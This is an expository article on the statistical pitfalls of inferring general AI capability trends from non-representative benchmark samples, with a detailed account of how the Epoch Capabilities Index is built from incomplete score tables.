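# Inferring general AI capability trends from non-representative samples of evaluations

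## What evaluations sample, and how a sample can mislead

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, software bugs to fix, or errands to complete on a mock website. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA adopted shared datasets and hidden test data to tell whether the projects it funded were making progress. Benchmarks are now also used to market new models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) points to several provisions of the European Union's AI Act that rely on them.

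People also use benchmark results to draw conclusions about AI in general, such as what level it has reached or how fast it is improving. These conclusions cover far more than anyone has tested. A statistical office that estimates unemployment draws a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Nobody draws AI evaluations that way. People choose which tasks to build, which models to run and which scores to publish. If what they observe differs systematically from what the conclusion covers, the result is selection bias, which more testing of the same kind does not reduce.

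### From a score to a claim

A model that scores 60% on a benchmark of 200 tasks succeeded at 120 of them, with the prompts, tools and number of attempts that the tester allowed. Anything beyond that is inference, which Freiesleben and Zezulka divide into steps, each depending on the ones before it. For example, if the tasks are faults in published Python programs, concluding that the model would repair about 60% of other such faults requires assuming that it did not learn from the test tasks in training, that the tasks are independent draws from a single distribution, and that there are enough of them. Expecting a similar result on other programming benchmarks also requires assuming that performance stays stable when the kind of fault, the language or the scoring rule changes. A conclusion about "software engineering" further requires reason to think that the tasks represent what the phrase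 means.

A claim about how fast AI capabilities are improving also requires assuming that the errors in inferring capability from evaluations stay about the same size from one generation of models to the next.

Even modest inferences from a sample of evaluations can fail. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the "benchmark lottery" hypothesis that small changes in the choice of tasks can substantially change how methods rank.

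### The target population: tasks, models and conditions of use

The target population is everything a claim is meant to cover, tested or not. For a claim about AI capability, that includes the tasks, the models and the range of conditions under which people use the models.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two quantities that are easily confused when a score is reported as a single percentage. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance across the larger set of all similar questions, so an estimate of it has to allow for the luck of which questions the test contains. NIST's *New Report* notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not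 in generalized accuracy. The larger set still consists of questions like those in the benchmark, so a wider confidence interval accounts for random variation among such questions but not for kinds of task that the benchmark leaves out.

The claim being made determines which tasks belong in the population. If the claim is that AI can do a given share of paid work, the population is paid work, but the share also depends on whether an hour of a surgeon's time counts the same as an hour of a cleaner's.

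"AI" is just as ambiguous about which models it refers to. It may mean the most capable model in existence, the best one the public can use, or the one most people have on their phones. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that the researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks much disagreement about AI progress arises because some people judge by a free voice assistant that fumbles simple questions, while others judge by an expensive programming agent that restructures whole codebases. The choice of models can also change the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, says that the public models alone can be read as a single jump on an otherwise steady line, but that this reading no longer works when a company's unreleased models are added.

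Conditions of use are everything about the setting except the task and the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes internal validity, whether a result is true of the test setting, from external validity, whether it is a fair proxy for behaviour elsewhere. A result can be internally valid without being externally valid. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has itself listed ways its software tasks differ from real ones, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*: a program scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are seldom tight and few mistakes have serious consequences. In medicine, a review of more than 500 clinical AI studies, cited in R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, found that nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data.

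### Where selection enters

Selection begins with the people who write the tasks. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) gives guidance for contributors to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A program must be able to check every task, the description must leave nothing to guesswork, and contributors should "Reject tasks where grading is subjective". Each task must also run identically over time, so it cannot depend on live outside services. These rules are sensible, since a test that passes wrong answers is a poor measure, but they also exclude a large part of ordinary work from the sample. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal may shift along the way, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well.

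*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest count of how often benchmark data are selected by convenience. The team searched the proceedings of leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences from 2018 to 2024, and 29 expert reviewers coded the 445 benchmark papers that met the inclusion criteria. Of these papers, 12.3% used only convenience sampling, meaning they took whatever datasets were readily accessible, and another 27.0% used it in part, for a total of about 39%. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, including 7.0% that used random sampling alone. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match with a reference answer.

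Bean and colleagues give an example of a misleading sample. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, and its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Results on those questions would therefore not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

The review's percentages are approximate, because agreement beyond chance between two reviewers coding the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies built without a conference paper. Random sampling does not by itself make a benchmark representative, because its designers first define the space from which they draw. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most readers could not have estimated even the random part of the error.

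*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks for AI agents (models that act in an environment such as a web browser) with the US labour market. Wang and colleagues collected 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and used a language model to map a subset of the tasks onto a US government catalogue of occupations. The tasks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues estimate that managers do 88% of their tasks digitally, yet management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples. For legal work the figures are 70% and 0.3%. Weighting occupations by pay instead of headcount does not remove the mismatch, since management is then even more important. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", meaning that benchmark builders favour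 fields where instructions are easy to write and success is easy to verify.

Benchmark builders' surroundings shape the sample as well. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which contained disproportionately many questions about men and Western places. The popular ones came mostly from elite Western institutions. Some builders acknowledge such limits. *SQBench* (2026) states that its 220 workplace tasks are not "a statistically representative sample" of organizational processes, occupations or deployments.

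Benchmark results cover only the models that someone chose to test. Leaderboards go out of date, and evaluators with limited budgets often test the most famous models first. Developers may also volunteer their own models. In one of the two tracks of the NIST testing programme described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, developers choose which models to submit. NIST keeps the test data hidden, which protects against training on the answers but not against this selection. Testers also choose the prompts, tools, computing power and number of tries. *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading* gives differences in set-up as a reason scores from different sources may not be comparable. A newer model's higher score may partly reflect a more generous set-up.

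Publication narrows the sample further, since companies want to report their successes. They may also choose which version of a model to test. The Decoder reports that Meta used a specially tuned variant of Llama 4 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better answer. Gathering scores from many benchmarks involves another round of selection. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a collection from the research group Epoch AI, which gives priority to benchmarks that are economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. For the tests it runs itself, Epoch AI also gives priority to those that are easy to run.

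### Missing results and saturated tests

Missing scores bias an average only if they follow a pattern. Suppose a company tests a model on five equally important benchmarks and gets 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, an average of 50%. If it loses two results at random, the average of the other three is noisier, but its expected value is still 50%. If it withholds the two lowest, the average readers see is 60%. Statisticians call results "missing not at random" when their absence is related to their values, even after accounting for all the observed data.

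That last condition matters because some patterned gaps are fairly harmless. Evaluators often stop running an old, easy test on strong models. The missing scores would have been high, but this is already clear from the same models' results on harder tests. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together, can use those results to account for the gap. When a company hides a score because it was surprisingly bad, there are no comparable results from which to infer it.

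Old tests become uninformative when they saturate, meaning that leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure how close a benchmark is to saturation. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio R, then compute an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. They use the term stagnation instead when the leading models have similar scores well below the maximum, but the index alone cannot distinguish stagnation from saturation.

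Of 60 widely used language benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The count of 29 depends on a debatable choice. To keep very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root when they compute the uncertainty. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test of 900 questions and the fifth scores 85%. Using the square root, 30, gives the test an index of about 0.71, which counts as highly saturated, while using all 900 gives an index close to zero. The ranking of benchmarks is more trustworthy than the proportion classed as saturated, because when Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92) but only 18.3% of the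 benchmarks stayed in the same category.

Saturation distorts trends because scores level off near a test's maximum even if the models are still improving. A test can also run out of hard tasks before its headline number shows it. Lee reports that in early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, still described the abilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

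The usual remedy is a harder benchmark, which can bias the trend upwards. *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading* points out that builders design some tests to defeat the leading models of the day, which makes the next models look better than they are. For example, two equally able models might each solve half of a large pool of questions, with one model's successes independent of the other's. If a builder keeps only the questions the older model failed, the older model will score 0% and the newer one about 50%. In reality, models tend to find the same questions hard, so the effect is smaller.

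The sample can also be skewed in the opposite direction. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that existing benchmarks heavily favour abilities that AI has already mastered and leave others, such as lifelong learning, largely unmeasured.

### Bias in a level and bias in a trend

A simple example shows the difference between the two kinds of error. Suppose that one fifth of all tasks are easy to grade and the rest are hard, and that a benchmark contains mostly easy-to-grade tasks. Success rates change as follows from an earlier model to a later one.

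| | Share of all tasks | Share of benchmark | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to grade | 20% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Hard to grade | 80% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| True average | | | 24% | 40% |
| Benchmark score | | | 38% | 75% |

The true average is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 24% for the earlier model and 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40% for the later one. With the benchmark's shares, the same success rates average 38% and 75%. Someone who treated the benchmark score as the true average would overstate the later model's level by 35 points and report a gain of 37 points instead of 16.

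The error equals the excess share of easy-to-grade tasks in the benchmark (0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7) times the gap in success rate between those tasks and the rest. The gap is 20 points for the earlier model and 50 for the later one, so the error grows from 14 points to 35.

If both groups instead improve by 20 points, to 60% and 40%, the gap stays at 20 points and the error at 14. The true average rises from 24% to 44% and the benchmark score from 38% to 58%, so both show a gain of 20 points. A constant bias therefore distorts the level but not the trend, while a changing bias distorts both. The bias would also change if the gap stayed the same but the make-up of the benchmark changed.

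Which constant errors are harmless depends on the scale. Adding 14 points to every score preserves the differences between scores but not their ratios. For a quantity that grows by doubling, multiplying every result by the same factor is harmless, so a test that overstates every model's result threefold still gives the correct doubling time.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers competed for years at image recognition. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected a new set of photographs by the same procedure and ran existing models on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the models did about 11% to 14% worse than on the original, so the original scores had overstated their accuracy, but their ranking held. The drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models, so the original scores, if anything, slightly understated how much the models had improved over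 time.

The gap may be widening for today's language models. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each success and works best where a program can check the answer. Karpathy expects checkable work such as programming to improve faster for that reason. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote for them. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review described a similar result from METR, whose staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful.

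These results are stronger evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. Measuring its growth would require scores on open-ended tasks for several generations of models, which few people have collected because such tasks are expensive to grade.

### Reweighting the groups

If the benchmark contains tasks of both kinds, one can correct the distortion by reweighting the two groups, which survey statisticians call post-stratification. Each easy-to-grade task should count 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, and each hard-to-grade task 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. In a benchmark of 100 tasks, the earlier model succeeds at 36 of the 90 easy-to-grade tasks and 2 of the 10 hard-to-grade ones. Its weighted successes are 36 × 0.22 ≈ 8 and 2 × 8 = 16, which add up to 24 out of 100, the true figure. For the later model, the sum is 16 + 24 = 40.

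The correction is easy to compute, but it requires knowing which group each benchmark task belongs to and that easy-to-grade tasks make up one fifth of the population, which takes a list of the population or a good survey of it. The ten hard-to-grade tasks also get four fifths of the weight, so one more success among them moves the estimate by 8 points. With 100 tasks in the benchmark, the correction roughly doubles the standard error of the earlier model's score, from about 5 points to about 10. The corrected gain of 16 points has a standard error of around 15 if the two models' results are treated as independent, so this benchmark could barely establish that there was any gain.

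The sampled tasks in each group must also be representative of that group. This is the most doubtful requirement, because the ten hard-to-grade tasks in the benchmark are probably there because somebody found a way to grade them. If the earlier model succeeds at 40% of those ten but only 20% of hard-to-grade tasks in general, the raw score and the reweighted estimate are both 40%, while the true figure is 24%. If the rules for task writers exclude subjective grading altogether, as Terminal-Bench's do, there are no hard-to-grade tasks to reweight, and someone would have to build them and pay people to judge the answers.

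## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its incomplete table of scores

Benchmarks saturate within a few years, and testers run new benchmarks mostly on new models, so an old model and a recent one often have no informative test in common. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. Averaging each model's available scores would make a model tested mostly on hard benchmarks look weak.

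*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a method for estimating the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Epoch AI uses this method for its public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number estimated from its scores on many benchmarks.

The method adapts item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the theory comes from educational testing, where it let testers compare students who had sat different exams. If some students sit both an easy exam and a hard one, testers can use their marks to work out how much harder the second exam is, and then place everyone on one scale. In the usual form of the theory, three things determine the chance of a correct answer: the person's ability, the question's difficulty, and the question's discrimination, which is how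 sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Ho and colleagues apply the same equation to whole benchmarks, with an AI model in place of the student and its percentage score in place of the chance of a correct answer.

### From scores to capability

The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) traces an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

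When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it 12%. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, so the slope is steep. A benchmark that runs from easy tasks to very hard ones has a shallow slope.

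For example, suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 1, benchmark B has a difficulty of 2, and both have a slope of 2. One model scores 73% on A. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, 2(C − 1) is about 1, so the model's capability C is about 1.5. Another model scores 27% on B. Since σ(−1) is about 0.27, 2(C − 2) is about −1, so this model's capability is also about 1.5. The method rates the two models as equally capable, even though they were evaluated on different benchmarks and their scores are 46 points apart.

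The example takes the difficulties as known, but in practice they are estimated from models that took both tests. If a third model scores 88% on A and 50% on B, its values of x are 2 and 0, so with slopes of 2, B must be one unit more difficult than A. Slopes come from comparing pairs of models. If the gap in x between two models is twice as large on A as on B, A's slope is twice B's. An error in a slope causes an error in the capability estimate. If B's slope were really 1, a score of 27% would mean a capability of about 1.0 instead of 1.5, a difference of almost a year of progress at the rate the paper estimates.

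The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore use WinoGrande as an anchor, setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. One unit is then the gain in capability that would raise a model's WinoGrande score from 50% to 73%. Using other benchmarks as the anchor changed the estimates only slightly.

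They estimate everything else by least squares. A program starts with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Regularisation discourages extreme estimates by adding a penalty that grows with the squares of the parameters, here with a strength of 0.1. Without it, a model that scored 100% on every test it took would have no finite capability estimate, because the curve reaches 100% only at infinity.

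### The scores and the gaps

The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 cells, so about a fifth are filled. The average model has between seven and eight scores. With the anchor fixed, the fit estimates 253 numbers, with about five scores for each.

Epoch AI produced some of the scores itself, on five benchmarks including FrontierMath, the science test GPQA Diamond and the programming test SWE-bench Verified. It used consistent set-ups and ran many of the same models on each. The other scores come from outside sources, whose set-ups often differ from model to model. Epoch AI notes that benchmark administrators often do not report the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. This makes it hard to explain why two testers get different scores for the same model.

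When a model has scores under several settings, Ho and colleagues use the highest. That suits a measure of a model's best performance, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so the rule slightly favours models that people test more often.

They also selected which models to include, focusing on highly cited ones and leaving out systems tuned for a single benchmark, such as the many agents built for SWE-bench Verified. They then dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such a model does little to show how the benchmarks compare, and its own estimate would be unreliable. With a looser rule, most estimates stayed similar, but more models came out implausibly strong or weak.

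The fit uses only the filled cells. This is safe if, given the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope, whether a score exists is unrelated to whether it would fall above or below the curve. Skipping an old, easy test does little harm because the equation already predicts a high score, such as 95% for a model with a capability of 1.5 on a test with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 2.

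Withholding low scores raises a model's estimated capability. Suppose a model scores 40%, 50% and 60% on three benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 2, and its developer publishes only the two higher scores. These average 55%, which corresponds to a capability of 1.6, compared with 1.5 for all three. The extra 0.1 units equal about two months of progress. If developers withheld results to the same extent every year, this bias would be constant and would not affect the trend.

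Missing scores can also mislead when nobody is hiding anything. If testers run a programming model mainly on programming benchmarks, most of its scores will overstate its general capability.

How much this matters depends on how well a single number describes a model. The equation explained 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A principal components analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension that fits this pattern.

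The exact shape of the curve matters less. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shape with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the two versions fitted almost equally well, with typical errors of about 10 percentage points. The two also did similarly well in cross-validation, in which the researchers hid some of the known scores and predicted them from the rest. However, somebody had chosen to produce and publish all the hidden scores, so predicting them well is only weak evidence about the missing scores.

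### The trend of 0.55 units a year

To measure progress, Ho and colleagues fit a straight line through the models that had the highest estimated capability when they were released. The line rises by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a year of progress would take a leading model from 50% to 75%.

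A constant rate on this scale means that the odds of success on a given benchmark multiply by the same factor every year. With a slope of 2, the factor is e^(2 × 0.55), or about 3. The method does not assume this steady rise, since its equation does not include release dates or computing power. But the steadiness depends on the scale, and another scale could rank the models in the same order while turning the straight line into a curve.

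Ho and colleagues compared the scale with METR's time horizon, a measure from outside the collection. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. They fitted a conversion on about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest, where capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median share explained was 62%. By this conversion, a year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, a doubling roughly every four months. The agreement suggests that the scale captures more than the quirks of the 38 benchmarks, although METR's tasks are mostly about software, which many of those benchmarks also cover.

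The estimated rate depends on the starting date. The main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards. Adding about 100 earlier scores lowers the rate to 0.42 units a year, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.46, and lowers the forecast for late 2028 by about 0.7 units. The two intervals barely overlap, so neither reflects the uncertainty from the choice of starting date. Ho and colleagues left out the early data because they cover only a few models and, in their view, are less relevant to the future. They acknowledge that an analyst could overfit by choosing the starting date. Epoch AI also advises caution about ECI estimates for models released before 2023.

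The timing of releases also affects the line. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with 2.65. That is a gain of 0.44 units a year, noticeably slower than the line's 0.55. A likely reason is that every record-setting model counts as one point. Records were rare in the year after GPT-4 but frequent from mid-2024, when capability was also rising faster, so the fast period contributes more points to the line.

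Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also fits trends to daily values interpolated between successive records, so that a burst of releases alone does not look like faster progress. Its broad conclusions about changes in the pace of progress were the same with this method.

### Dropping benchmarks at random

To see how much the trend depends on individual benchmarks, Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random subset of the 38 benchmarks. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so no small group of benchmarks is responsible for the trend. This range is about as wide as the confidence interval around the original line. The choice of benchmarks therefore adds about as much uncertainty to the rate as the scatter of the models does.

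This does not show that the 38 benchmarks represent AI capability in general. A random subset of a collection tends to resemble the collection, however its compilers chose it. Suppose that half of the work people care about is of a kind that none of the benchmarks tests, and that models improve at it by only 0.2 units a year. If the two halves count equally, the true rate is about 0.38. Random subsets of the 38 benchmarks would still give about 0.54, because none of them covers the missing half. The range would be just as narrow and would not include the true rate.

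Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks probably lean towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general are far from covering all economically useful tasks. The method also requires scores between 0% and 100%, so Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks such as WebDev Arena that rate models with Elo scores, which are calculated from wins and losses in direct comparisons. These comparisons are a common way to judge work that has no single correct answer. The collection still covers some of this work, since it includes a creative-writing benchmark that scores stories against a list of criteria.

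A more informative test would compare trends across different kinds of benchmark, such as those with easily graded tasks and those with hard-to-grade tasks. The paper compares just one pair of categories, benchmarks whose results developers report and benchmarks whose results they do not, and finds only a small difference in estimated capability. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but scales them to the same level as the general index. These indices can show that a model is better at mathematics than its overall capability suggests, but not that AI as a whole is better at mathematics than at programming.

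### How much each benchmark counts

The least-squares fit gives every score equal weight, however many questions the benchmark contains. MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, produces one score per model, and so does a benchmark with a few dozen tasks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately would double its weight without adding any new information. Suppose a model's result on one benchmark implies a capability of 1.4 and its result on another implies 1.6. If the benchmarks are otherwise similar, the estimate will be near 1.5. Splitting the second benchmark moves it to about 1.53.

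Real benchmarks often come in families. The public index currently has one entry for FrontierMath's three lower tiers and another for its hardest tier. It also has separate entries for the first and second versions of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Another test in a crowded field gives that field more influence on the index, regardless of the field's importance. Ho and colleagues note that users can apply the method to a different selection of benchmarks or give more weight to the ones they trust.

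Item response theory is usually applied to individual questions, so splitting a benchmark in two doesn't change the result. Epoch AI used this question-level version in 2026 for an index of mathematical ability, with results from several tests. The equation is the same, except that each question has its own difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks because many tests have no public question-level results, and they preferred a wider range of tests to finer detail. The question-level version would still give more weight to a field with more questions, so it would not remove the bias in what people choose to test.

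New benchmarks cause a different error. Few models do well on them at first, so most of their scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where a small change in score produces a large change in the benchmark's estimated difficulty. Suppose only one model, with a capability of 2.5, has a score on a new benchmark, and the slope is 2. If the model scores 4%, the estimated difficulty is about 4.1. If it scores 2%, the estimate is about 4.4. A two-point change from 50% to 52% would move the estimate by only 0.04.

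Ho and colleagues think that their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The fit could then also overestimate the capability of the first models that do well on such a benchmark, because it would treat the test as harder than it is. However, those models' scores would also help correct the difficulty estimate. Capability estimates are therefore less certain for the latest models than for models from a year or two earlier, which have taken many tests that were moderately difficult for them. This makes it harder to tell whether the pace of progress has recently changed.

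### The public index in late 2026

The index now covers more ground than the paper did. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, with ECI scores for 264 models.

| Source of the scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own tests | 13 | FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam, Remote Labor Index |
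| Developers' reports | 14 | MMLU, GSM8K, WinoGrande |

Of the 14 benchmarks in the last group, 13 date from 2022 or earlier, so developers' selective reporting should mainly affect the estimates for older models. If it made those models look better than they were, the index would understate progress since then. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose flattering results, but argues that its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the effect because they include scores whatever the outcome. However, leaderboard operators still choose which models to test.

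Epoch AI adjusts the raw scores before using them. Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options gives 25%, so Epoch AI rescales the results so that 25% counts as zero. It also corrects for known errors in benchmarks. In the first version of FrontierMath, 43% of the problems in the three lower tiers had errors, so Epoch AI rescales those scores so that the highest achievable result counts as 100%.

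The additions include METR's time horizon and two benchmarks that take their tasks from paid work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. They make the collection more varied, but recent models' scores now depend partly on kinds of task that models from 2023 never attempted. Comparing the two generations relies on a chain of overlapping models and benchmarks, and on the assumption that all the benchmarks measure the same capability. The paper checked its own scale against time horizons, but the same check would be partly circular for the index because it includes METR's results.

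Epoch AI anchors the public scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals roughly 24 points, and its trend of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

Benchmarks differ greatly in how much of this scale they cover. In Epoch AI's example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, leading models would cross that range in less than a year on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.

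In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of possible values for each unknown and uses the data to estimate how probable each value is. For capability and difficulty, the starting range is wide and favours no value over another. The published ECI is the mean of the resulting distribution, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the model's capability if the equation and its assumptions hold. The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so an unusual score on a noisy benchmark has less influence.

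The switch changed the scores only slightly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an average change of about 1 point for models stronger than GPT-4. The main benefit is that Epoch AI can now attach probabilities to comparisons between models. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities are for capability as measured by the 59 benchmarks, and they do not account for how a different set of benchmarks might rank the models.

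Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%. Scores outside that range are less informative about a model's capability. In a simplified model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The rule excludes unreliable estimates, but it could also delay an ECI score for a new model that does very well on nearly every benchmark, until testers have enough harder ones.

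Because Epoch AI fits all the scores together, new results can change the estimates for old models. Epoch AI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 142.5 in an early version of the index that covered 147 models. By September 2026 its score was 146.9, although the anchors were the same. Some of the increase may come from additional results for the model, or from a change in how Epoch AI combined different settings. The 4.4-point increase is equivalent to almost four months of recent progress, so scores from different editions of the index are not safe to compare.

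The latest published trend uses data from 1 September 2026, before the switch to the Bayesian fit. Epoch AI fits one line to the record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to the earlier record-setting models that don't reason this way. Scores rise by 14 points a year on the first line and 6 on the second. The second line is much less certain because the estimates for early models are imprecise. The 90% interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130, a range equal to about a year and a half of progress at the slower rate.

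If the faster line continued, a record-setting model in early November 2026 would score about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record. That is at the upper edge of the interval, so the result is unusual for the old trend but compatible with it, and the change of method could account for about a point. Bogaart and colleagues describe the result as a notable jump but only one data point.

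## Re-analysing the scores for one capability or several

If one underlying capability largely determined how well a model does on any test, an unrepresentative sample of benchmarks would do little harm. Mathematics, programming and reading benchmarks would all be imprecise measures of that capability, and with enough benchmarks their individual quirks would average out. The ECI's single number per model is easiest to defend under this assumption.

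The idea comes from human testing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews later evidence that this factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. More importantly for sampling, general factors obtained from separately built sets of tests correlate above 0.95.

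Suppose general ability accounts for 64% of the variation in scores on each test, and the other 36% is specific to that test and unrelated to the specific parts of the other tests. The average of 20 such tests then correlates 0.99 with general ability, and the averages of two sets of 20 with no tests in common correlate 0.97 with each other.

However, a general factor need not be a real ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests could correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small, independent abilities. If there are 100 such abilities and each test draws on a random 60, two tests share 36 on average and their scores correlate at about 0.6. If the correlations arise this way, a new test will fit the pattern only if it draws on the same abilities.

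### How much one dimension explains

Analysts often look for such a dimension with principal component analysis. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and they usually rescale the columns to have the same spread. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

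For two benchmarks that correlate 0.8, the first component is their sum, which accounts for 90% of the total variation, and the second is their difference, which accounts for 10%. If the benchmarks were unrelated, each component would account for 50%. A large first component is therefore weaker evidence of a single capability when there are few benchmarks. Parallel analysis allows for this by comparing the components with those from random tables of the same size.

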